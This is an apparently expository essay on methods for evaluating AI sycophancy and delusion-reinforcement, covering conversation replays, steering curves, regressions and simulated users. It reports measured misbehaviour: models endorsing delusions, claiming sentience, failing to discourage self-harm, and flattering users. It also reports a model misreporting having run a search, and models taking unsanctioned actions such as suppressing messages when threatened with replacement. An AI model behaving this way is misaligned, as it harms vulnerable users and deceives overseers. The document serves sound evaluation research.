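Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed conversations from 18 of the 19 people in the earlier log study of reported harm. They cut the transcripts into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and selected 589 windows. At each user message in a window, a model received the window up to that point and wrote one reply, which the researchers scored and discarded. GPT-5.1 checked the replies for 16 behaviours: five forms of sycophancy, four "delusional" behaviours, three that concern the relationship with the user, two that facilitate violence or self-harm, and two that discourage it.

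The researchers tested 16 models, some at more than one reasoning setting. The oldest was GPT-4 Turbo, from 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, from spring 2026. The table covers four of the behaviours and gives the percentage of replies that showed each one.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Ascribes grand significance | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
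|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 23.6 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.1 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 18.5 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 54.5 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
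| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.8 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

The rate of endorsing delusions ranged from 0.2%, for GPT-5.4 Mini, to 62.3%, for Grok 4.20. Since the users' words were the same throughout, this is strong evidence that the models differ in how they tend to respond to these conversation histories. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo on the first three behaviours, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. A low rate of bad behaviour also didn't guarantee good behaviour. Qwen3.5-9B seldom endorsed delusions, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of the replies where the judge looked for this.

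The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation before each window. With 350 extra messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages, so the two figures come from partly different sets of conversations. In a regression that adjusted for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, each extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 points and relationship behaviour by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. The effects on sycophancy and on facilitating harm were indistinguishable from zero.

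### Why GPT-4o scored lower than its own transcripts

The "delusional" category combines endorsing delusions, claiming sentience, misrepresenting abilities and raising metaphysical themes. The original transcripts scored 86.2% in this category, but GPT-4o scored only 50.3% when the researchers reran it on the same histories, even though it had written most of the original replies. For endorsing a delusion alone, the score fell from 85.4% to 36.7%.

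Moore, Mock and colleagues expected a large gap because they had selected harmful conversations. For each behaviour, they generally started with the 10% of windows in which the original chatbot had shown it most often, then kept those that displayed it clearly. Suppose each reply from a chatbot has a 50% chance of being delusional. Among windows with ten replies, about one in 18 will contain eight or more delusional replies by chance. If an evaluator keeps only those windows, the average rate in them will be 82%. Running the same chatbot on them again will give 50%, because the new replies have not been selected. Statisticians call this *regression toward the mean*.

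The example exaggerates the effect, since real delusional replies cluster in particular conversations. If a chatbot always gave a harmful reply after some conversation histories and never after others, selection would pick out the first kind, and a rerun would reproduce the original rate exactly. The rate falls on a rerun only to the extent that the original rate came from luck.

Some of the selected histories seem to invite such replies. In the rerun, GPT-4o claimed to be sentient in 45.4% of its replies, about twice the 21.2% that Moore and colleagues found for chatbot messages in their original log study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. The selection of histories could explain much of the gap, but these scores can't show how much.

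There are at least four other possible causes.

- **The mix of original models.** GPT-4o wrote only 64% of the original replies in the selected windows. The model is unknown for 26%, and most of the rest came from GPT-5 versions. This can't explain much. Even if every reply from another or unknown model had been delusional, GPT-4o's own rate would have been (86.2 − 36.3) ÷ 0.637, or about 78%, assuming the same mix in the delusional windows.
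- **The version of GPT-4o.** The rerun used the version dated 20 November 2024. OpenAI changed the model in ChatGPT after that, including in the April 2025 update that made it more flattering.
- **Missing history.** The original chatbot could often draw on much more of the conversation than the 20 messages in a window. In the rerun, the first reply in each window had no earlier messages behind it at all.
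- **Missing product settings.** The rerun left out ChatGPT's system prompt and memory. It isn't clear which way this pushes the result. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found nearly twice as much negative behaviour from GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface as in ChatGPT itself, which is the opposite of the gap here. They used a different version, a simulated user and chats without memory.

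One new reply per selected history is not enough to show how much each of these causes contributes to the gap. Rerunning GPT-4o on randomly chosen windows would help, because selection could not explain any gap that remained.

### What counts as a fair comparison

Comparing the new models with the original transcripts makes them all look better than they are. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% in the delusional category, which is 70.6 points below the transcripts but only 34.7 points below the rerun of GPT-4o (95% interval 27.7 to 41.6). About half of the apparent improvement came from factors that also lowered GPT-4o's score. Grok 4.20 scored 70.0%, which is 16.2 points better than the transcripts but 19.7 points worse than the GPT-4o rerun.

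The bias can also favour the original model. For the two protective behaviours, the researchers looked for windows in which the original chatbot had discouraged harm. The original chatbot discouraged violence in 19.1% of replies, but GPT-4o did so in only 7.2% in the rerun.

Rerunning the original model removes the effect of chance, but the choice of histories can still bias the comparison. Suppose two models each always fail on 100 of 1,000 histories, with no overlap. If an evaluator collects the first model's failures and runs both models on them, the first will fail every time and the second never, although they are equally bad overall. DelusionEval's histories come mostly from GPT-4o's failures, so the 34.7-point difference describes how GPT-5.4 handles situations that GPT-4o handled badly. It may overstate the difference across all conversations with vulnerable people. An evaluator who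 wants the overall difference should choose histories without looking at the replies, or collect failures from each model and run every model on all of them.

### Inheriting another model's replies

When a conversation is replayed with a different model, that model receives earlier replies that it did not write, marked as its own. Poor results can therefore mean that the model is bad at recovering from earlier harmful replies, rather than prone to producing the first one.

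Anthropic uses this feature deliberately to test whether a model can recover from an earlier model's mistakes. *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025) describes having newer models continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that users had shared through the feedback button. Older Claude models had handled some of these conversations badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. In separate multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, they scored 86%, 78% and 56% respectively. The comparison is loose because the scenarios differed, but it suggests that inherited replies hurt Opus 4.1 much more than Opus 4.5.

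The models did much worse on sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet all three had scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy when another model played the user. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasised pushback, which users can find excessive. The low percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic did not filter these conversations for sycophantic replies, so some may have needed no correction.

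Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a later test that did select conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. Because the conversations were selected for sycophancy, that comparison is fair only if Opus 4.6 also wrote new replies to the same histories. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training data it added to reduce sycophancy, because many things change between models.

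The user's later messages also come from the original conversation, so they answer replies that the new model never gave. The replay therefore doesn't measure how the new model would have affected the user, whether by calming them at the third message or by making things worse.

Testing a model at several points in a conversation helps show how much its responses depend on what came before. Nothing comes before the first message of a user's first conversation. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested models at the first message of a simulated conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116, according to 404 Media. DelusionEval's windows mostly don't allow this check, because a window's first message may come from well into a conversation.

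### Replaying ordinary traffic

OpenAI has measured how much the histories inherited from the original conversations distort replays of ordinary ChatGPT use. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages uniformly from ChatGPT traffic, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they counted the same kinds in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four releases.

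For GPT-5.4, the researchers replayed conversation histories recorded with GPT-5.2 and, later, with GPT-5.4 itself. Comparing the two replays shows the effect of using another model's histories. Comparing the second replay with real use shows the error caused by flaws in the test setup, such as unrealistic tools. These flaws caused most of the largest errors. The worst was a 21-fold underestimate of how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. With a perfect setup, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error across all the forecasts as 1.5-fold.

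These figures suggest that inherited histories have a limited effect on replay results when the two models are closely related and the conversations are ordinary. Replaying a delusional GPT-4o conversation with Claude or Grok is a much bigger change, and nobody has published the same check for it.

The forecast for emotional reliance was poor even within OpenAI's own models. The replay predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly below the 12.6 observed with the previous model, but the real rate was 32.1. This threefold error is larger than any caused by inherited histories in any category, so the test setup must account for at least part of it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates overall, though reliance might be expected to build up over several turns.

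The results also show a drawback of OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had previously led a model to misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying randomly chosen conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the older tests did so in 7. Three of the older tests' misses were ties, because those tests found no extremist replies from either model. Replay was less impressive against the simplest forecast, that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, though it did so in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

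Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using recent private data. Using the replays, they correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rare harms are harder to measure this way. OpenAI does not expect its own replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a sample of 100,000 will usually contain no such cases.

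## Changing the user's words with the model held fixed

An evaluator can also do the reverse of a replay, keeping the model fixed and changing the user's words. In the invented case, the evaluator could describe the theory of primes and gravity identically to the same assistant in three separate conversations, as a user who believes it, a user who gives no opinion and a user who doubts it. If the assistant's verdict tends to follow the user's view over many repetitions, the user's view caused the change.

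Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, explain why a test of sycophancy needs this comparison. To call a reply sycophantic is to claim that the same model would have answered differently if the user had leaned the other way, and no single reply can show that. They added a sentence leaning towards or against one answer to 1,500 questions, put them to six models, and scored each model by

S = log₁₀(share choosing the answer when the user leans towards it ÷ share when the user leans against it)

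On moral dilemmas from Reddit, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, meaning it chose a verdict about 3.3 times as often when the user leaned towards it as when the user leaned against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times. These ratios become unreliable when the lower share is near zero. On another task, Mistral had a score of 5.97. A score that high is possible only because Mistral never chose the answer when the user leaned against it, and the researchers add a millionth to both shares to avoid dividing by zero. Adding a thousandth instead would have given a score of about 3.

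The version with no opinion matters because models also change their answers without pressure. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave models a short moral story and wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They use *deference* to mean that the second verdict follows whichever side the user names, and *capitulation* to mean that the model abandons the first verdict more often than it does after the neutral remark. In a partly trained version of the open model OLMo-3 7B, the verdict changed 46% of the time after the neutral remark, and an opposing opinion added 24 percentage points. Without the neutral remark for comparison, a researcher would have attributed the full rate of about 70% to the user's opinion, although most of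 those changes would have occurred anyway.

### Reversals in everyday advice

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, ran a paired test on 17 models. They wrote 600 topics, 50 in each of 12 areas of everyday advice such as health habits, personal finance and relationships. For each topic, they asked each model 30 times whether the practice was good or bad, and kept the topic for that model if at least 80% of the answers agreed. They then asked again 30 times in new conversations where the user stated the opposite preference without arguing for it. Of the 10,200 combinations of model and topic, 9,682 passed the filter, which gave 290,460 labelled replies.

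The share of replies that reversed the model's usual verdict ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B. All eight closed models and two of the nine open ones stayed at or below 17.5%. Reversals were most common on education (39%), relationships (32%) and the workplace (32%), and least common on the environment (7%) and health (13%).

The user's message set the direction of each reversal, but how readily a verdict was reversed depended on the model. Every model received the same kind of message, in which the user stated a preference against the model's usual verdict without giving a reason, and some models reversed ten times as often as others.

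The low rates are less certain than the high ones. A model that answers "good" 80% of the time passes the filter, and would appear to reverse its answer in 20% of replies even if it ignored the user. Most verdicts were probably more consistent than that, but an evaluator should still subtract the rate at which the model gives the opposite answer to the neutral question. Jiang and colleagues also told the models not to mention the user's preference, so that the replies would read like answers to a neutral question. A deployed assistant can write "since you dislike it, skip it", so it may reverse its verdict outright at a different rate.

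The researchers wanted the replies in that form to train *detectors*, programs that judge from a reply alone whether it is a reversal. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random reversal above a random steady reply. Guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained on one family of models averaged 66.7% on new topics from the same family and 59.5% on other families. Training on several families at once gave 79% to 87% on an unseen family, though under a different test set-up. Jiang and colleagues left tests on realistic conversations of several turns to future work, so nobody knows how well the detectors would do on real logs. Even with better training, a detector can't always identify a reversal from the text alone, because the same sentence calling a practice bad may be a reversal from one model and the usual verdict of another.

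### When following the user is legitimate

A user who says they dislike running has given an assistant a good reason not to recommend it to them. Preferences matter when the question is what would suit the user, and only the user knows some facts, such as how a medicine made them feel. This may partly explain why Jiang and colleagues found that reversals were common on personal topics and rare where a shared norm applies. A preference still doesn't justify changing a general verdict from good to bad, but the test allowed only those two verdicts, so a model could not answer "good for most people, perhaps not for you".

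Bhattacharjee and colleagues separate the two kinds of agreement by having a judge model label the user's claim before assessing the reply. A claim can be valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or unverifiable because it concerns private experience. The judge counts agreement as inappropriate only if the claim needed correction, and it counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as a different error. Its verdicts matched the human majority's on 275 of 299 examples.

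New evidence is another legitimate reason to change an answer. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) give the example of a patient who changes their mind after hearing a doctor's diagnosis. To exclude such cases, they chose questions about the world where an ordinary user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and discarded any message that either of two judge models flagged as containing new evidence. They also distinguish between tasks. An assistant can reasonably write one-sided talking points for a debate about school uniforms, but if a doctor who has misread a patient's symptoms asks for a report supporting discharge, the assistant should question the premise.

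Models sometimes defer to users more out of ignorance than sycophancy. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models a question, then had a scripted user push a particular answer three times. On hard logic puzzles, the models adopted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not solve, but in only 3.5% of those about puzzles they could reliably solve. When the researchers reran two of the models with maximum reasoning, neither adopted a wrong answer to any of the puzzles. Someone who can't work out an answer may reasonably give weight to a person who sounds sure, so the 35.5% is weak evidence of flattery. However, a model that presents the borrowed answer as its own conclusion still misleads the user.

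Evaluators therefore have to decide what the model should do before they run the test. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) describes sending the same four escalating messages to 60 models, after writing down the position each model should keep. The paper acknowledges that giving in could be reasonable, so its scores depend on those positions.

### From a pair to a curve

A pair compares only two levels of steering, but users vary widely in how hard they press their views. A *steering curve* shows how often a model gives a harmful reply at each of several levels, from a neutral question to sustained insistence.

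Botas and colleagues summarise such a relationship in one number. For each of 349 claims they generated 32 messages that ranged from sceptical to convinced, and had judge models estimate how strongly each message and each reply supported the claim. They then fitted

log-odds(support in the reply) = α + β × log-odds(support in the user's message)

separately for each claim. The average β, times 100, is the model's Pander Score. In conversation it ranged from about 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2 among the flagship models. At a score of 28, a user who moves from 20% to 80% confidence moves an otherwise undecided model from about 40% to 60%. When the user assigned a task instead of discussing the claim, Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. A model that never changes its answer for any reason would score zero, so a low score is reassuring only if the model also responds to evidence.

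A model's tendency to follow the user may rise unevenly or even fall as the user's wording gets stronger, and a straight-line fit can hide this. Bhalla and Gligorić found that models mostly followed the user more as the user expressed more certainty, but on contested questions Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the user at the highest level of certainty. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) found that stronger statements made concessions more likely for only one model, Ministral 14B, and less likely for GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro. Repetition also added little. Under escalating pressure, the chance of a first concession was highest at the first push in 55 of 56 combinations of model, pressure and question set. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues similarly found that 84% of the answers adopted by the end of a conversation first appeared after the first push. Evaluators should therefore test every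 level, because a model that passes a hard level may still fail an easier one.

The exact wording of the user's messages also affects results. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) reports a test of three small models with a standard script and 12 alternatives by two other writers. On average, models abandoned correct answers 13 to 29 percentage points less often with the alternatives, depending on the model. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that wording had much smaller effects, probably because they changed only the opening of each message and kept the sentence that pushed the answer. In Botas and colleagues' study, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on messages written by one language model than on those written by another, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Each level of a curve therefore needs several phrasings, preferably by different writers, and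 a ranking of models is more trustworthy than the height of any one curve.

### From the curve to a rate in real use

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assigns each request x an elicitation probability p(x), the chance that a sampled reply shows the behaviour. The expected rate in deployment is the average of p(x) over the requests real users send. With a steering curve, this average is the failure rate at each level times the share of requests at that level, summed over all levels.

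Suppose two invented models have the following curves.

| Steering | Share of requests | A fails | B fails | Adds to A's rate | Adds to B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0% | 4% | 0.00 points | 3.60 points |
| Mild | 7% | 1% | 8% | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Strong | 2% | 5% | 15% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Extreme | 1% | 60% | 62% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| All requests | 100% | | | 0.77% | 5.08% |

B fails 6.6 times as often as A overall. About 71% of B's failures (3.60 of 5.08 points) follow ordinary requests with no steering, whereas 78% of A's follow extreme steering.

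An evaluator who tested only at the extreme level would miss all of this. The rates would be 60% and 62%, and with 200 replies from each model, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 10 points. The evaluator would conclude that the models were equally bad, and might also blame users for both results.

The comparison also depends on the user mix. If extreme requests rose from 1% to 10% of the total, and unsteered ones fell to 81%, A would fail 6.17% of the time and B 10.30%. B would then fail only 1.7 times as often, even though neither model had changed. For the same reason, there is no single way to attribute part of the gap to users and the rest to models. An evaluator can estimate the mix by labelling a random sample of real requests, preferably the first messages of conversations.

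Most of the testing should go to the level of steering where most requests fall. If A gave no harmful replies in 300 tries without steering, its true rate there could still be as high as 1%. A rate that high would add 0.9 percentage points to A's overall rate, more than doubling it.

The curve can be summarised in ways other than its average, and Jones and colleagues concentrate on measures for failures so serious that a single one matters. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n requests. In 1,000 requests from the mix above, this would almost certainly be 60% for A and 62% for B, so the two models would score nearly the same. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure in n requests, which over 100 requests would be 54% for A and 99.5% for B. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. It is 1% for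 both models at a threshold of 50%, but 3% for A and 100% for B at a threshold of 3%. The average seems the most useful summary for flattery, where the harm depends on how many people receive it, but the worst request may matter more for help with a weapon.

Jones and colleagues also used a small test to forecast the highest probabilities in a large deployment, by extending the trend among the test's ten highest values. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse tests. They assume that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, so their method does not cover a change in the mix of users.

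### Separating a default from a response to incitement

Models A and B differ mainly in what they do unprompted, and hardly at all under extreme pressure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) measures default behavior and behavior under pressure separately for *propensities*, which are systematic tendencies in a model's behavior. The study tested 12 models on four propensities, including appetite for risk and a tendency to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with no system prompt, to measure its default, and then under seven system prompts that ranged from a strong push in one direction (−3) to an equally strong push in the other (+3).

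Many propensities can be too weak as well as too strong. A reckless model and a timid one both choose badly between bets, for example. The researchers therefore give each question an acceptable band from b_low to b_high, and model the chance of a good answer by a model with propensity θ as roughly

P(good answer) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_low)) × σ(a(b_high − θ))

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how sharply performance falls off at the edges. They then find the θ that best fits each model's answers. Deference to users could have a band like this too, since an assistant that never yields would ignore corrections.

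A model's default behavior and its response to incitement were different properties. Llama 3.2 had a strong default towards taking risks (−2.79) but followed instructions closely in either direction, with a correlation of 0.95 between instructed and measured levels. A Nemotron model was almost neutral between introversion and extraversion (−0.14) and barely followed instructions about it (0.12). One version of Qwen 3 responded unevenly to instructions about risk (0.41).

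The correlation measures how consistently a model follows instructions but doesn't measure how far it moves. A model that moved in a perfectly straight line from −0.1 to +0.1 would have a correlation of 1, so an evaluator also needs the slope. The pressure here came from system prompts, which are part of the product in most deployments. A model may respond differently to the same pressure from a user.

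### Apportioning influence by regression

When several things vary at once, a regression can estimate how much each one changes the outcome. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, used this approach to find out what leads models to act against people's wishes, for example by suppressing a message they should have passed on. They built 11 settings in which they could vary 12 factors independently, such as whether the model's stated goal conflicts with its users' and whether its instructions discourage acting without approval. They drew the factors at random, collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted

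log-odds(unsanctioned action) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

The intercept b differs for each model and setting and measures how readily that model misbehaves there before the factors are taken into account. Each c is the effect of one factor. Because the factors varied independently, a large effect of one can't be due to another, as it could be in chat logs, where some factors usually occur together.

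Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. Between mild and extreme steering, the failure rates of the invented models A and B rise by similar amounts, 59 and 54 points, but A's odds of failing rise about 149-fold and B's about 19-fold. Odds are better for describing how a model responds to pressure, though percentage points are better for counting the people affected.

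The researchers also divided the explained variation between six "strategic" factors, such as threats to replace the model, and six others, such as the instructions about acting independently. They calculated the strategic share by averaging those factors' contribution when added first and when added last. This share was slightly over half, with most models between 30% and 70%, but the researchers find it unclear what to infer from these figures.

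Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues came closer to separating the user's influence from the model's. Their regression used the type of task, the model and the style of pressure to predict whether the model would adopt the user's answer. Its fit was 0.523, where 0 is no better than a constant guess. Removing the type of task lowered the fit by 0.485, removing the model by 0.139 and removing the style of pressure by 0.009. Models endorsed the user's personal choices in 77.0% of conversations but gave up easily checked facts in only 1.3%.

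These figures are not shares of responsibility. They add up to 0.633, more than the total fit, because removing a factor also removes its interactions with the others, so each interaction is counted twice. They also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The tasks ranged from simple facts to personal decisions, while every style of pressure pushed the same answer in the same core words. The 0.009 therefore shows that the framing of a push made little difference, but it does not measure how much the push itself mattered. The models differed despite their small figure, with rates of endorsing personal choices ranging from 38.6% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

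The way researchers develop their tests can also exaggerate the effect of steering. If an evaluator keeps rewording a steered message until a model fails, and then removes the steering, the failure rate will probably fall partly because of regression toward the mean. Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost no unsanctioned behaviour and had to revise their settings until some appeared. To reduce this bias, they tested each revision on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. An evaluator drawing a steering curve can take a similar approach by revising the messages at all levels together and then measuring the final curve with fresh replies.

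## Building simulated users for counterfactual tests

The user messages used to compute a steering curve are the same whatever the model replies, so they cannot show how a user would respond to a different answer. A *simulated user* is a language model or script that plays the user in a test conversation. It can respond to a model that the real user never used, and it stands in for the user's side of the conversation, P(u_t | history).

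In the invented case of the theory of primes and gravity, an evaluator could give two assistants the same first message from a simulated user and see whether that user decides to resign in either conversation. The result depends on how the simulated user is built, and a badly built one can shift blame from the model to the user or the other way round.

### The parts of a simulated user

1. Choose traits that the person has before the conversation starts, such as their situation, beliefs and style of writing.
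2. Write rules for how the user reacts when the assistant agrees, disagrees or offers something.
3. Fix the opening message.
4. Decide when the conversation stops.
5. Run the same user, played by the same simulator with the same settings, several times against every assistant.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built 500 scenarios for testing sycophancy in roughly this way. Each has a profile, a texting style and a plan of the arguments or pressure the user can use in each of five messages. One open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays every user and adapts the plan to the assistant's replies. In the mildest scenarios, the stakes are trivial and the user accepts correction, while in the most severe, the stakes are serious and the user keeps pressing. Because stakes and persistence rise together, either could explain a higher failure rate in the severe scenarios. The researchers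 also drafted each scenario twice. If a particular DeepSeek model failed on only one version, they kept that version. This selection inflates failure rates and may count against models with similar weaknesses.

The rules for how a simulated user reacts to the assistant can matter as much as the user's traits. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding assistants, includes two kinds of user that behave identically at first and differ only in what they do after the assistant responds, so no single-turn test could distinguish them.

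In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) limited how much their simulated users could react to the assistant. They used 40 reports of chatbot-reinforced delusion to create 30 personas, each of whom moves from no distress to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others on a preset schedule. The simulator chooses the persona's words but cannot make the persona calm down early. Every assistant therefore faces the same level of distress at the same turn, but the test gives no credit to an assistant that would have calmed the user.

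When the simulated users were delusional, fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed a delusion to any degree, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53–61% for three smaller open models. When the same personas were distressed but not delusional, every model stayed below 6%, so a test using only those personas would have missed the large differences in the models' dispositions.

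The stopping rule can also favour one assistant. *SIM-UT* (2026), which tests chatbots that advise patients how urgently they need care, ends a conversation after ten turns, when the chatbot refers the patient to a clinician, or when the simulated patient has no more questions. The last condition is realistic because people do leave when they are satisfied. But if a flattering assistant satisfies a user in three turns and a candid one spends ten turns disagreeing, the candid one has more chances to fail. A fixed length avoids this problem but keeps some simulated users talking after they would have left.

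### Keeping the user the same

The same written persona can produce different simulated users depending on which assistant they talk to. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The language model playing him infers whatever the persona leaves out from the whole conversation. It may play him as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or as someone who rarely exercises if the coach speaks in general terms. If the second version of the man reports being more satisfied, that coach may be better or the man may be easier to please.

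L denotes the stated traits, X the unstated traits and A the assistant. In a randomised experiment with people, the distribution of unstated traits is P(X | L) whichever assistant they are assigned. In the simulation it is P(X | L, A), so the assistant affects traits the user is supposed to have had before the conversation.

Lin and colleagues detect this *user drift* by asking the simulated user, after the conversation, about something the assistant could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. They measure how much the answers differ between assistants using the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If 40% of users say yes after meeting one assistant and 60% do after meeting the other, the distance is 0.2. Chance alone produces some distance in a small sample, so it is useful to compare the result with the distance between two batches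 of conversations with the same assistant.

The researchers found substantial drift in most of their tests. To reduce it, they added some of the simulated user's answers to the persona for both assistants and ran the conversations again. Adding income, education and similar details sometimes made the drift worse at first. Details related to the subject of the test helped more. For the user with the theory, these might include how long they have believed it and what their friends think of it. Drift needs to be checked even when the simulated user's messages are believable. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that responses can be realistic while the estimate of an intervention's effect is wrong.

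A simulated user's persona can also fade as the conversation goes on. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play students with ADHD in 28-turn conversations and rated the symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the persona or giving a short reminder slowed the later part of the decline by 22–38%, and instructions aimed at the behaviours that had faded slowed it by 87%.

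Fading makes assistants look better late in a conversation, because an insistent user who becomes agreeable exerts less pressure. But the most effective correction steered the student back towards their initial behaviour. In a test of persuasion, this would undo any real effect the assistant had on the user. It seems safer to remind the simulator of its reaction rules than to hold its behaviour at a fixed level.

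### Labels taken from the end of a conversation

Evaluators often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as one who gets frustrated, and look for examples in logs. A common method is to label each finished conversation and train a simulator to write the user's messages given the label. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that this builds the logged assistant's behaviour into the simulated user. They call this error *look-ahead bias*, because the simulated user's first message already depends on how a conversation with another assistant ended.

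Their example is a shopping assistant that can recommend either a good item or a poor one. Users buy the good item 80% of the times it is recommended and the poor one 20% of the times it is recommended. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5). A new assistant always recommends the good item, so its true success rate is 0.8.

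To test the new assistant, an evaluator draws labels for the simulated users in the proportions found in the logs. Half are labeled "buys" and half "leaves", and they behave accordingly whatever the assistant recommends. The simulated success rate is therefore 0.5. It would also be 0.5 for an assistant that always recommended the poor item, whose true success rate is 0.2.

The general result has the same form. Write ẑ for the label. For a conversation with label ẑ, the simulated probability equals the true probability multiplied by

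∏ P_old(ẑ | history, u_t) ÷ P_old(ẑ | history, u_t, a_t), over all turns t

averaged over the possible labels if the labelling is uncertain. Each factor compares how likely the label was before and after the assistant's reply. In the example it is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and 0.8 × 0.625 gives the reported 0.5. Both probabilities come from the old assistant's logs, so improving the new assistant does not remove the error.

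### Why long conversations make it worse

Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens when the new assistant differs from the old one. Let ρ_t be the probability that a user with label ẑ would send the message u_t when talking to the new assistant, divided by the probability that the simulator gives to that message. A ratio of 1 means the simulator is right. Multiplying the ratios over a conversation gives W_T = ρ_1 × … × ρ_T, the weight that would correct the simulated user's messages. If the variance of ρ_t is at least η at every turn, then

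Var(W_T) ≥ (1 + η)^T − 1

The variance of the correction grows at least geometrically with the number of turns. Each ratio averages 1, so its average square is at least 1 + η, and these averages multiply from turn to turn.

They illustrate the first step with users who make one of two requests, A or B, equally often. With the old assistant, A always succeeds and B succeeds half the time. With the new one, the rates are 50% and 10%. Therefore, 2/3 of successful conversations in the old logs began with A, compared with 5/6 with the new assistant. The ratio is (5/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1.25 for A and (1/6) ÷ (1/3) = 0.5 for B, and its variance is 0.125. If every turn contributed that much, the variance of W would be at least 2.2 after 10 turns and 9.5 after 20. By a standard approximation, 1,000 simulated conversations of 20 turns would then give no more information than about 95 correctly sampled ones.

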